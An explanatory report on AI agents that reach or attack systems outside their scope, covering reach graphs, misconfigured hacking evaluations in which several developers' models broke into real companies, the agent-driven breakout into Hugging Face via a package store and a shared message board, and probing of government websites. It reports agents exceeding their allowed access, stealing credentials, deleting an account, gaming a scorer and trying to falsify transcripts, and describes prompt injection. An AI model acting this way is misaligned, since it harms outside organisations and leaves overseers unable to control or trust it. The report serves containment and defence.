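# How AI systems reach or disrupt systems they were not meant to touch, and how this is contained

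## What it means for an AI system to reach a system it was not built to touch

On 19 June 2026 an AI agent hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI had set the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes a company spokesperson as saying "our models took actions we did not intend".

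Any AI system connected to the internet can affect computers unrelated to its task. How much this matters depends heavily on which computers it can reach. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems.

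### Agents, credentials and scope

An *AI agent* is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. A *tool*, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, turns the model's output into an action. The model only produces text. A surrounding program reads part of that text as a command, executes it with the tool and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next command. A *run* is one attempt at a task and can contain hundreds of these cycles. Some agents start other agents to handle parts of the work.

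Most tools need a *credential*, which is a password, key or token that proves its holder may use a system. The system checks the credential but not what it is being used for, so an agent with a valid key gets in even if the key's owner did not intend that use.

The *scope* of a task is the set of systems and actions that the operator, the person or organisation running the agent, has authorised. The definition includes actions because an agent can do something unauthorised inside a system it is allowed to use. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an AI assistant that took two steps its user had not approved when asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

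An AI system's scope is what its operators intend it to touch, and they often leave part of that intention unstated. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes tests in which Claude was instructed to find a hidden piece of information, with no stated limits on where to look. Anthropic thinks a clear list of permitted and forbidden systems would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether.

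An agent's *reach* is all the systems it can affect, directly or through other systems, whether or not they are in scope. A *critical system* is one whose failure endangers life, essential services or public administration. The Medicare portal hardly meets that definition, since it gave researchers access to aggregate statistics and was separate from the system that handles Medicare itself. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent had not compromised that system. If the portal had held a working login to it, the same intrusion would have been far more serious. Judging or preventing an incident therefore requires knowing how systems are connected.

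### Reach as a graph

A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a set of points (nodes) with lines between them. Here each node is a system, and an arrow runs from system A to system B when A can send B something that B acts on. That something may be a command, a file, an email, a software update or simply a wrong number that B uses in a calculation. The arrow needs a network path from A to B. It also needs B to accept what arrives, either because A has permission or because B has a flaw that makes permission unnecessary:

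arrow(A, B) = path(A, B) and [permission(A, B) or flaw(A, B)]

An administrator can therefore delete an arrow either by cutting the path or by both removing the permission and repairing the flaw. Removing the permission alone does not delete the arrow while the flaw remains. The Medicare portal was a public website, so anyone could reach it, and it permitted requests for published statistics. According to OpenAI's email to the Australian authorities, the model found a way to make the server carry out instructions without any private account or password. No change to anyone's permissions would have closed that opening.

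An agent's reach is every node that can be reached from it by following arrows, over any number of steps. In an invented example of how quickly reach grows, a hospital introduces a scheduling assistant and intends it to use two systems, the calendar and the mail server. The mail server delivers to recipients outside the hospital. The calendar logs in to the hospital network with a service account (an account for a program rather than a person), which also gives access to the staff directory server. The directory server administers the building controls, because the hospital uses its staff list to decide who may open which door.

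| Arrow | What travels along it | Why the arrow exists |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant → calendar | New and changed appointments | The task requires it |
| Assistant → mail server | Messages to patients and staff | The task requires it |
| Mail server → outside recipients | Delivered messages | Ordinary work of a mail server |
| Calendar → staff directory server | Logins and changes to staff records | The calendar's account also opens the directory |
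| Staff directory server → building controls | Door permissions and settings | The directory server administers the controls |

The assistant was meant to reach two systems but can reach five, counting all outside recipients as one: the calendar, the mail server, the outside recipients, the directory server and the building controls. Each connection has a sensible reason, and quite possibly a different person approved each one. The technician who reused an existing account for the calendar may have done so years before anyone thought of an assistant.

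Suppose the hospital now gives the calendar its own account, which opens no other system. If the directory server has no flaw that would let the calendar in anyway, this deletes the arrow from the calendar to the directory. The directory becomes unreachable, and so do the building controls, because the only route to them led through the directory. That leaves three reachable systems. Cutting the arrow between the directory and the building controls instead would have left four. If the mail server also used the old account to log in to the directory, the calendar's new account would not have reduced the number of reachable systems, because the second route would remain. To protect a system, an administrator needs to find an arrow that lies on every route to it.

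The agencies' guidance includes real examples of mistakes like the hospital's: a calendar bot with access to everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The agencies also point out that if one agent fully trusts another, whoever compromises the trusted agent can affect the one that relies on it.

A drawing of this kind can overstate or understate what the assistant can reach. It overstates reach when an arrow carries only a narrow kind of message. For example, the assistant can write an appointment into the calendar, but this doesn't give it access to the directory server unless it can also make the calendar use the calendar's own account there. The count of five is therefore an upper limit on what the assistant could reach along the known arrows, and it doesn't measure how likely the assistant is to do so.

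Leaving an arrow out of the graph is the more dangerous error. In the Anthropic case, neither the company nor its testing partner, Irregular, knew that the test machines had internet access. During a test, one Claude model published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them was a scanner at a security company that was not mentioned in the task. The scanner routinely installed new packages to check them for malware. This connected the agent to the security company, but nobody drawing the graph from the agent's side would have had a reason to include that company.

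Arrows can also appear during a run. An agent that finds a password on one system can use it on the next, as the same model did when it took credentials from the security company and used them to get further into its infrastructure. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* attributes to OpenAI the statement that an agent's effective reach is limited by the privileges it obtains and the systems it can access. The word "obtains" allows for privileges gained during a run. If the hospital's directory server stored the password for the payroll system, and the two could communicate over the network, the correct count would be six.

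### Coupling: how an effect travels

A *coupling* is a link through which a change in one system alters another. Two couplings that look the same in a diagram can differ greatly in how much time they leave for someone to intervene. The usual terms for this difference come from the sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 book about accidents in high-risk technologies.

Coupling is tight, in Perrow's sense, when there is little slack between two parts. What happens in one affects the other at once, the steps have to follow a fixed order, and nobody can pause the process or substitute something else. Coupling is loose when delays, detours and improvisation are possible. In the hospital, the arrow from the directory server to the doors is tight because a nurse whose record disappears is locked out of the ward the same minute. The arrow from the mail server to an outside recipient is looser because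 a mistaken message may sit unread for an hour, and a second message can correct it.

Perrow also distinguished simple (or "linear") interactions from complex ones. In simple interactions, parts affect one another in an expected and familiar sequence, or at least in a way that operators can readily see. Interactions are complex when the sequence is unfamiliar or unplanned and operators cannot see it or immediately understand it. This distinction is independent of coupling. Perrow classed a dam as tightly coupled with simple interactions, a university as loosely coupled with complex ones, and a nuclear power station as tightly coupled with complex ones. He held that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems with both tight coupling and complex interactions, but other researchers dispute this.

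Agents can add to both properties. The six agencies say agent systems often consist of tightly coupled, interdependent components. In a scenario they invented to illustrate the danger, one agent plans, another retrieves information and a third executes. A small coordination fault makes them plan the same work repeatedly. The extra traffic strains the system, parts of it fail, and agents further along accept false output from the failing parts as true. An operator who looked only at the last step would see a wrong answer but no sign of the coordination fault behind it.

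### Four causes

An AI agent can affect a system it was not built to touch by using an open path in error, by breaking in, by being hijacked by an outsider, or through a shared dependency, which requires no break-in.

When a path is open, the agent uses an existing connection and does not have to defeat any protection. The path may be open by mistake, like the internet access in Anthropic's tests, or for another purpose. For example, Frontier Security, an American testing firm, had left the code-hosting site GitHub reachable from a test machine so that the machine could maintain its software packages. The model under test, Kimi K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, fetched the test's answer key from GitHub. As ComplexDiscovery says, this was not an escape, because the rules on outside addresses allowed the connection.

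In a break-in, an agent gets past a protection that had worked, or seemed to, until then. The Medicare agent first used the portal normally and, after a refusal, chose to "scale the fence", as Marles put it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes something similar on a larger scale. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test network and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

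An outsider can hijack an agent only if an arrow on the graph points to that agent. The outsider places text where the agent will read it, worded so that the agent treats it as an instruction. This is called *prompt injection*. In the agencies' example, hidden instructions in a phishing email lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. On the graph, the outsider can now reach everything the agent can. If the hospital assistant reads incoming mail and acts on it, anyone with the hospital's email address may be able to reach the building controls in a few steps. Security engineers call such an agent a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that somebody with low privileges manipulates into using them. Because the agent acts under its own valid identity, the logs look normal and the attack is detected late.

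An AI system can disrupt another system through a shared dependency, without breaking in or exploiting a security flaw. Suppose the hospital rents its calendar from a supplier that also serves the local ambulance dispatcher, and the assistant retries a failing booking many thousands of times. Each request is within the assistant's permissions, but together they slow the supplier's service for all its customers, including the dispatcher, even though the assistant never contacted the dispatcher.

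These causes describe single steps from one system to another better than they describe whole incidents. Anthropic contrasts its own cases with OpenAI's because OpenAI's models exploited a novel vulnerability to escape isolation, whereas Claude went out "via an open path". That is true of the step from the test environment to the internet, but at the next step Claude also broke into real organisations, through weak passwords and services that required no login. The distinction is still useful because each step needs its own remedy. Checking the test network's connections would have exposed Anthropic's open path, but would not by itself have revealed a vulnerability that nobody knew about. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, whose advice ComplexDiscovery summarises, also cautioned that lumping the incidents together could lead organisations to the wrong corrective measures.

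An effect counts as unintended when the agent's operator did not want it, even if an outsider who hijacked the agent did. This excludes deliberate attacks with AI tools, where the people running the tools wanted the intrusion. There were many such attacks in autumn 2026. WXXI News, in *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack*, reported intrusions in Canada, at the European Commission and at Britain's welfare and pensions department, though Canada did not link its case to the others. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reported more at American government bodies and infrastructure operators.

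## Internet connections left open by mistake

The simplest way for an AI agent to reach a stranger's computer is over an internet connection that the agent's operators believe is closed. The operators tell the agent it is working in a sealed simulation. The agent looks for its target, finds a real company's server and attacks it as part of the exercise. In 2026 this happened with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, each time in a test environment run by Irregular, the contractor in the Anthropic tests described above.

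The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a player breaks into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Human security specialists train on them too. AI developers use them to measure how well a new model can hack before they release it, and they often switch off the filters that would block hacking in the public version. An open connection is more dangerous here than in most other settings because the agent has instructions to attack something, and network isolation is the main thing that keeps those attacks away from real systems.

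### The four Anthropic cases

Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got online and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. In all six, the prompt described a simulation without internet access. Six runs is about one in 23,500, but that figure doesn't measure how often an agent with an open connection attacks outsiders, because many of the other runs may have given Claude no reason to look beyond the exercise.

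Four of the six runs hit the same company. Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched the domain name of a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble with the simulated target, then came across the real company and broke in. In a follow-up assessment published in September, Anthropic looked most closely at the run with the most aggressive actions. In that run, the model spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target before it found the real company. It then downloaded the email addresses of all the company's users (it counted 433), copied chat histories and deleted an account.

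Claude Mythos 5 created the malicious package. Its exercise included a document with instructions for a fictional company's employees to install a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. No package of that name existed, so the model published one on the real PyPI for the fictional employees to install. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that ran the package belonged to security vendors inspecting new packages in closed environments. That probably limited the damage, but the credentials the model took from one vendor gave access to that vendor's live database.

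In the third case, an internal research model was attacking the correct target when the test environment shut that machine down at its configured 24-hour limit. The model scanned roughly 9,000 targets looking for the missing machine. It mistook neighbouring machines on the network, which belonged to outsiders, for other contestants' targets. It broke into some of them before it recognised a real company's name and stopped.

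Anthropic's July search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling transcripts, the written records of what a model did, for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. The runs included a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four cases and no others of similar severity.

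The January case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. It tried to end the run with a command, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its test software. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also found a way onto the internet, got into an outsider's machine and found a password there that gave it administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make access easier and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the model used up its allowance of text.

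In three of these four cases, Claude went outside the exercise after it failed to find the flag or the target disappeared. An exercise that has become unsolvable gives an agent a reason to look elsewhere, and the people running it may not notice that it has broken.

### OpenAI, Meta and Google

An OpenAI model also reached a real website because the name of one fictional target matched a real domain. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that Irregular had told OpenAI's models they had no internet access, although a misconfiguration had left them connected. The model exploited a basic weakness in the site and also found and used credentials for operating it. Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way.

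Meta has published less. According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta confirmed that its evaluator's misconfiguration had put the model Muse Spark 1.1 online and that the model had exploited a weakness at an unnamed company. The Information reported that the model also altered that company's internal environment, but Meta did not confirm this. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying that the cases at Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI did not involve a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action".

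Google's case became public in September, although the tests took place in May. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* reports that the Gemini model got into systems at three real companies. It guessed passwords at one and entered the other two with credentials from a public repository. At least one of the test's invented companies shared its name with a real one. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said Gemini had believed the three websites were within the scope of the test. Google said the model stopped in all three cases and caused no harm. The affected companies remain unnamed, so this account relies largely on Google's statements.

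All four developers' cases therefore trace back to one evaluator. Irregular told reporters that the Meta and Google cases came from the same issue as those at other laboratories. McKay (2026), in *Google's Gemini Hacked Three Companies in May*, cites the New York Times for the same common thread, unauthorised internet access during Irregular's tests. The developers' accounts give different amounts of detail about how each agent got online:

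| Model | Why it attacked an outside system | How it got online |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | It thought a reachable machine belonged to the exercise | Same route as the internal research model |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company shared the target's name | Directly from the test machine |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It treated the public registry as part of the exercise | With credentials it found during the exercise |
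| Anthropic's internal research model | It took neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets | Through the machines it had been told to attack |
| OpenAI model | A real website shared the target's name | Misconfigured test environment |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Not stated | Misconfigured test environment |
| Google's Gemini | A shared name, in at least one of three cases | Unintended access in the test environment |

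Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single test scenario, in which a malicious employee tries to access a company's production database. It adds that later disclosures by Irregular's customers are not materially separate incidents. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, which describes a different scenario in each of its cases and at least three ways of reaching the internet. Irregular may be referring only to the name collision, since it says its post is mainly about that incident. The developers' cases share an evaluator and an environment that should have been offline, but correcting one setting would probably not have prevented them all.

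The number of cases is also a poor guide to the number of victims, because one company whose name and weak security make it an accidental target may appear in several laboratories' reports. Irregular says several customers' models attacked the same real domain. When Claude Opus 4.7 broke into its accidental target, it found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI systems had left there.

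### Isolation that nobody had tested

Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It also says that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests began could have prevented the intrusions or made them less likely.

A check for open internet connections has to run inside the test environment, because a network diagram shows only the intended connections. Before each run, a small program on the test machine tries to contact an outside server that the tester controls. If any traffic gets through, the run does not start.

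That program's results depend on where the tester runs it. On the machine where the agent starts, it would have exposed the direct connection that Claude Opus 4.7 used. It would probably have missed the other Anthropic cases, where the way out led through target machines or depended on credentials hidden in the exercise. An agent gains access as it succeeds at the exercise, which adds arrows to the graph above during the run, so the tester has to repeat the attempt from every machine the agent might take over and with every credential it might find.

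People could hardly do these checks by hand. Irregular says it typically runs thousands of simulations for a customer within 48 to 72 hours, often with different settings. An automatic check can keep up with that schedule and run again whenever a machine restarts or a setting changes. A clean result means that the routes the program tried were closed. It is little evidence about routes that depend on an unknown flaw, like the one OpenAI's models used on their way to Hugging Face.

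### Invented names that turn out to be real

Irregular normally checks that an invented company name doesn't belong to an existing company or website. It missed the real domain in this case because the domain was not widely known. Even a thorough search can go out of date, since someone could register the name the next day. Irregular now wants to check names again before each run.

A more reliable method is to use names that nobody can register. In 1999 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, reserved the endings ".test" and ".example" for testing and documentation. A web address with one of these endings leads nowhere on the public internet, so an agent that follows it will not reach a stranger's site even if the connection is open. Some blocks of numerical addresses, set aside for private networks or for examples in manuals, offer similar protection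 because the public internet does not carry traffic to them.

Reserved web addresses would not have solved the whole problem. Claude Opus 4.7 found the real company while searching for anything else that belonged to the fictional one. A search for a company's name can turn up a real company with the same name whatever web address the exercise uses, so the name needs a separate check. Reserved address endings also make an exercise look artificial, which is a drawback for evaluators who want a model to behave as it would in a real network. They can instead register an ordinary domain and keep control of it for as long as the exercise is in use.

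The package case involved a related mistake. The exercise mentioned a package name that nobody had claimed on a public registry, so anyone who claimed it could deliver software to whoever installed the package. The designers could have registered the name themselves or given the agent a private copy of the registry. Whatever names the designers chose, only a closed network would have helped with the research model, which went through neighbouring network addresses after its target vanished.

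### A connection without an owner

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Irregular supplied the environment and controlled its connection, while Anthropic, which wrote the prompt, told the agent it had no internet access. Apparently nobody was responsible for checking that the prompt matched the environment.

Irregular argues that some exercises need controlled internet access because real attackers have it, and that without it the results are a weaker guide to the danger after release. If a firm runs some tests online on purpose, staff can recognise a connection left open by mistake only if they know what the developer and the evaluator agreed for that test.

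They could settle this with a short written record of each connection's purpose, who may open or close it, and who last tested it and when. A connection without a named owner would stay closed. Irregular says it plans to work with its customers to document the setup, assumptions and parameters of each exercise. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees the scope of outside tests and how it assesses requests for internet access. As ComplexDiscovery points out, the contracts' division of responsibility is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether either side broke an agreement.

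The record should also state what the agent may do with the connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts the Irregular cases with a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access and named some systems as out of scope, but according to OpenAI, it had not told the agents which uses of the internet were allowed. Agents in this test also took unsanctioned actions on real services.

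### A false statement in the prompt

A model that finds a real website after being told it has no internet access can conclude either that the prompt is wrong or that the website is part of the simulation. Exercises of this kind often contain realistic details, so a convincing website doesn't show which is true. Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that uploading its package to the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet around it was simulated and went ahead, since the false statement about internet access had removed a reason to stop.

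This explanation fits Mythos 5 and the internal research model better than it fits Claude Opus 4.7 and the early version of Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was taking part in the exercise, because it could reach the company's site from the exercise network. The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, and it also thought it had permission. Both models treated being able to reach a system as permission, which would be reasonable on a closed network because the organisers would have put every system there. The false statement may therefore have misled these models too, though less directly.

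None of Anthropic's four prompts listed which systems were in scope. Irregular says the instructions in the name-collision scenario did give the internal addresses where the model should find its target. Both accounts can be true, because telling an agent where the target is does not forbid it to look elsewhere. The missing prohibition seems to have mattered. When Anthropic replayed part of the Opus 4.7 run with an added note from the operator that access was prohibited, the model left the real site alone every time. When Anthropic instead added evidence that the company was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

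A prompt for such an exercise should therefore say truthfully whether the machine might be online, list the permitted systems and forbid all others. It should also offer a way to give up, and someone needs to test that this works. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with instructions that allowed the model to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Replays with edited records can't fully reproduce the original conditions, but these suggest that the lack of a working way to give up in the January case may have contributed to the intrusion.

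An accurate prompt doesn't make an open connection safe. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in its models, largely because Claude had said it believed it was in a simulation. It revised that view in September after finding that Mythos 5 often carried on in replays despite strong evidence that the internet was real. Google did not regard Gemini's behaviour as misalignment, because the model had stopped. Whichever view is right, an agent on a closed network could have made the same mistakes without reaching anyone outside.

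## Agents that break into other systems to finish a task

A closed network protects outsiders only if the agent inside it cannot break out. On 8 May 2026, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access and could not open the files. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to get online by attacking an internal store of software packages, one of the few services it could reach. The attempt failed, but in July other OpenAI agents got out through the same store and then broke into Hugging Face.

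### How a blocked task leads to an intrusion

When an agent can't finish a task in the intended way, it can stop and report the failure or keep trying. The longer it keeps trying, the more of its remaining options lie outside its scope, such as a neighbouring machine, a password in someone's file, or another company's service. Its only reason for accessing these systems may be to finish the task.

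The length of a run therefore matters. If an agent has a probability p of trying something out of scope at each step, the probability that it does so at least once in n steps is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in a thousand, an invented figure, the formula gives about 10% for 100 steps and about 83% for 1,800 steps, which is roughly how many Claude Opus 4.7 spent on its intended target before it found a real company. Real steps are not independent, so the formula only illustrates the effect. OpenAI found something similar in its own data, where its agents could become more likely to take part in the Hugging Face intrusion as their tasks got harder and their reasoning got longer.

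Training can raise p as well, because rewarding a model for completing a task makes whatever it did more likely in future. If the model completes a broken exercise by unintended means, it can learn to do the same when another exercise is broken. OpenAI describes an agent that had to publish a post with a particular time on a locally hosted social media site, which offered no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, found that its browser ran with full administrator rights and used them to change the time. Another agent had to recreate a hidden software library by testing inputs against it, but instead found a way to read the library and copied it. Both behaviours earned a reward. When OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from one of the training runs behind the model that drove the Hugging Face intrusion, it found that this kind of probing had increased as training went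 on.

Many tasks in ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was running in July, may have been broken in this sense. In each task, the agent is told of a weakness in a program and must exploit it to retrieve a flag. No model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed when they began to communicate with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Part of that gap probably arises because an agent stops once it solves its task and has no further chance to look around.

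An unsolved task may still be solvable. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness. If that estimate and OpenAI's count are both right, models had already obtained some correct answers without using the intended weakness. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, tasks without an apparent solution also pushed models towards more transgressive methods, according to Cyber Daily.

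### From the package store to Hugging Face

The agents reached Hugging Face through a series of connections between systems, most of which existed for a good reason. The first was to OpenAI's internal package store, a JFrog product called Artifactory. OpenAI's test machines could not contact public software registries directly, so they used Artifactory, which could fetch material from the internet. The isolation depended on Artifactory passing along only what OpenAI intended, but the agents used previously unknown flaws in it to send their own requests.

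OpenAI kept the runs in separate environments, but many were also linked by a shared Artifactory credential, which let them all write to the same place. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a protein database file guessed that an agent elsewhere might have it and left a note on Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. The shared credential permitted all of this, so the agents did not need to break in. In late June, agents also found a flaw that let them use this credential to gain administrator access.

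The agents' traffic then overloaded Artifactory, which stopped working on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed that flaw and removed the shared credential from new runs, although its incident response staff had not understood what the notes meant. The credential was gone before the Hugging Face intrusion began, but the agents apparently kept the habit it had made possible. OpenAI had trained its research model during the weeks when the notes and the internet access were available. On 8 July, a day after tests resumed, agents got online again through a different, previously unknown flaw. Agents running the research model also found a new way to leave notes, by using folder names as messages.

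These notes linked runs that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. An agent normally loses what it has learned when its run ends, but here passwords and working methods stayed on the board for later agents to use. Roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched used the board between 8 and 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues counted more than 70,000 messages and files. Some of these agents divided work among themselves. One with a large remaining budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and some of the recipients passed parts of their work on to others.

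Agents got into Hugging Face using credentials that were already public. On 10 July, an agent found 14 of them in a dataset that anyone could download from Hugging Face's own site, and posted them on the board. They belonged to ordinary users and allowed the holder to upload files. Agents had also gained access to two other systems, which they used mainly to reach something else. They found a leaked password for an account at another company, which OpenAI does not name, and used the account to store files. They also took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left accessible without a login, and launched parts of the attack from there.

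The last coupling was tight in Perrow's sense because Hugging Face's servers process uploaded datasets automatically, with no person involved. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset it had built to make a server disclose confidential information. According to OpenAI's timeline, the server did so three minutes later, and Hugging Face production credentials were on the message board within half an hour of the upload. That afternoon, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

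The agents ran code on 41 of the production servers that handle datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single server to administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of servers that a company manages as one. They used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's private network, which let them bypass some of the protections on its code. One agent changed a private code repository and proposed the change for adoption, but it never became part of a product. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

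About 700 agents took part in the attack. Once it was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents that were active and read the board joined. The new arrivals did not each have to find a way out of the test network, because one was already posted.

Blocking Artifactory would have helped more than keeping users' Hugging Face passwords from being published, because without those passwords the agents could have kept looking for other leaks. Artifactory was the main way out of the test network, and without it or something like it, the agents could not have posted the passwords for one another. The agents needed permission to fetch packages and nobody knew about the flaw, so the reliable fix was to remove that route. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from that environment.

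### What the agents were after

According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to cheat by looking for the solutions online instead of doing the tasks. AI researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward for a task without completing it as intended. Wijk and colleagues, two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, examined about 1,300 transcripts and reached a somewhat different conclusion. They think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the *scorer*, the program that marks the answers, worked.

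Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the correct flag for any task. But they had concluded from the benchmark's published paper that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method, so they needed to make these flags look honestly earned. They hoped to find records of earlier runs on Hugging Face, because these might show how the scorer made its decision.

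The agents were wrong about the scorer. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's version did not check transcripts, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the flag it already had. Much of the effort in the intrusion went into getting past a transcript check that did not exist.

To study motive, the investigators had AI agents label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The labels could overlap: 97 agents showed interest in the scorer or its source code, and 89 in finding a solution or other agents' records. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for around 60%, and finding solutions and records for roughly 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the labelling, was one of the two models that had taken part in the intrusion. They also consider the two motives hard to tell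 apart, so their disagreement with OpenAI is mostly one of emphasis. It still affects the remedy, because keeping answer keys off the internet would remove a reason to look for solutions but would do little about an agent that already has the answer and wants to hide where it came from.

The evidence mostly suggests that the agents had no aim beyond the tests. The agent that handed out the assignments hoped that Hugging Face's servers might also host the programs it was supposed to attack. When other agents found no evidence of this, it appeared to lose interest in the intrusion. Many agents tried to falsify their transcripts, but the reasoning that the investigators saw about this concerned the automated scorer, and reasoning about how to deceive people was rare and weak.

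The agents did not work only on their own tasks, so "no aim beyond the task" needs qualification. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own run so that others could learn how the scorer behaved. Two-thirds of the 100 agents also showed a broader interest in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure, without necessarily having a use for them yet. OpenAI had trained the main model to persist and to collaborate with other agents, and this behavior may result from that training when there is no official channel for collaboration. The investigators' remit did not include assessing whether the agents would have caused worse harm in other circumstances.

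Unlike Claude Mythos 5 in the package case, these agents did not justify their actions by claiming that the internet was simulated. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the named weakness, and many recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of scope. One noted this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### Ordinary research on government websites

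OpenAI describes the Hugging Face intrusion as an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents. That may be true of its scale, but an obstacle alone was enough to cause similar behavior in the agent with the spreadsheet and in the agent that entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal while researching medical spending.

According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, the Medicare agent got past repeated access blocks, retrieved non-public data and wrote files to an internal server. Australian officials knew of no access to anyone's personal Medicare information. Writing to the server is more worrying than retrieving the data, because an agent that can write to a system may be able to change how it works. Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian govt website* reports that OpenAI later apologised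 for the intrusion.

Evidence from North America comes largely from Transluce, a nonprofit AI research laboratory in San Francisco. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined records from two public services: urlquery.net, which scans web addresses, and Arquivo.pt, the Portuguese web archive. Arquivo.pt fetches and saves pages on request. Agents had used this function to send requests to other sites and read the replies, which left copies in the archive.

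Transluce found two crude, unsuccessful hacking attempts. One targeted the US Department of Education's civil rights data, and the other targeted the collection search of Library and Archives Canada. The archive had captured 899 requests to the Canadian site, including the hacking attempts on 28 May and 9 June. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security told Reuters there was no indication that government systems had been compromised.

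Cable and colleagues also found agents using aggressive methods short of hacking on the websites of the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and agencies in five states. Some of these methods broke the sites' explicit rules. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used SEC and Census Bureau sites, among others, in unexpected ways, according to Khaama Press' *AI Agents Attempted to Hack US and Canadian Government Websites, Researchers Say*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agents had compromised the sites or seen non-public information.

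| Site | Task | What the agents reached | Did a break-in succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia | Research on medical spending | Public and non-public files, and an internal server to which the agent wrote files | Yes |
| SEC and Census Bureau, US | Not stated | Public sites, used in unexpected ways | No evidence of one, according to OpenAI |
| Department of Education, US | Apparently ordinary research | No non-public data found | No |
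| Library and Archives Canada | Apparently a search for historical records | No non-public data found | No |
| Other US federal and state sites | Apparently ordinary research | No non-public data found | Transluce describes tactics short of hacking |

The Medicare task is the only one described by someone who had access to the instructions. Transluce inferred what the agents were looking for from the requests they sent. It could not see requests that reached a government site without passing through the archive or the scanner, so there may have been more than the two attempts it found. It also did not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, though the tactics resembled activity it had previously linked to the company.

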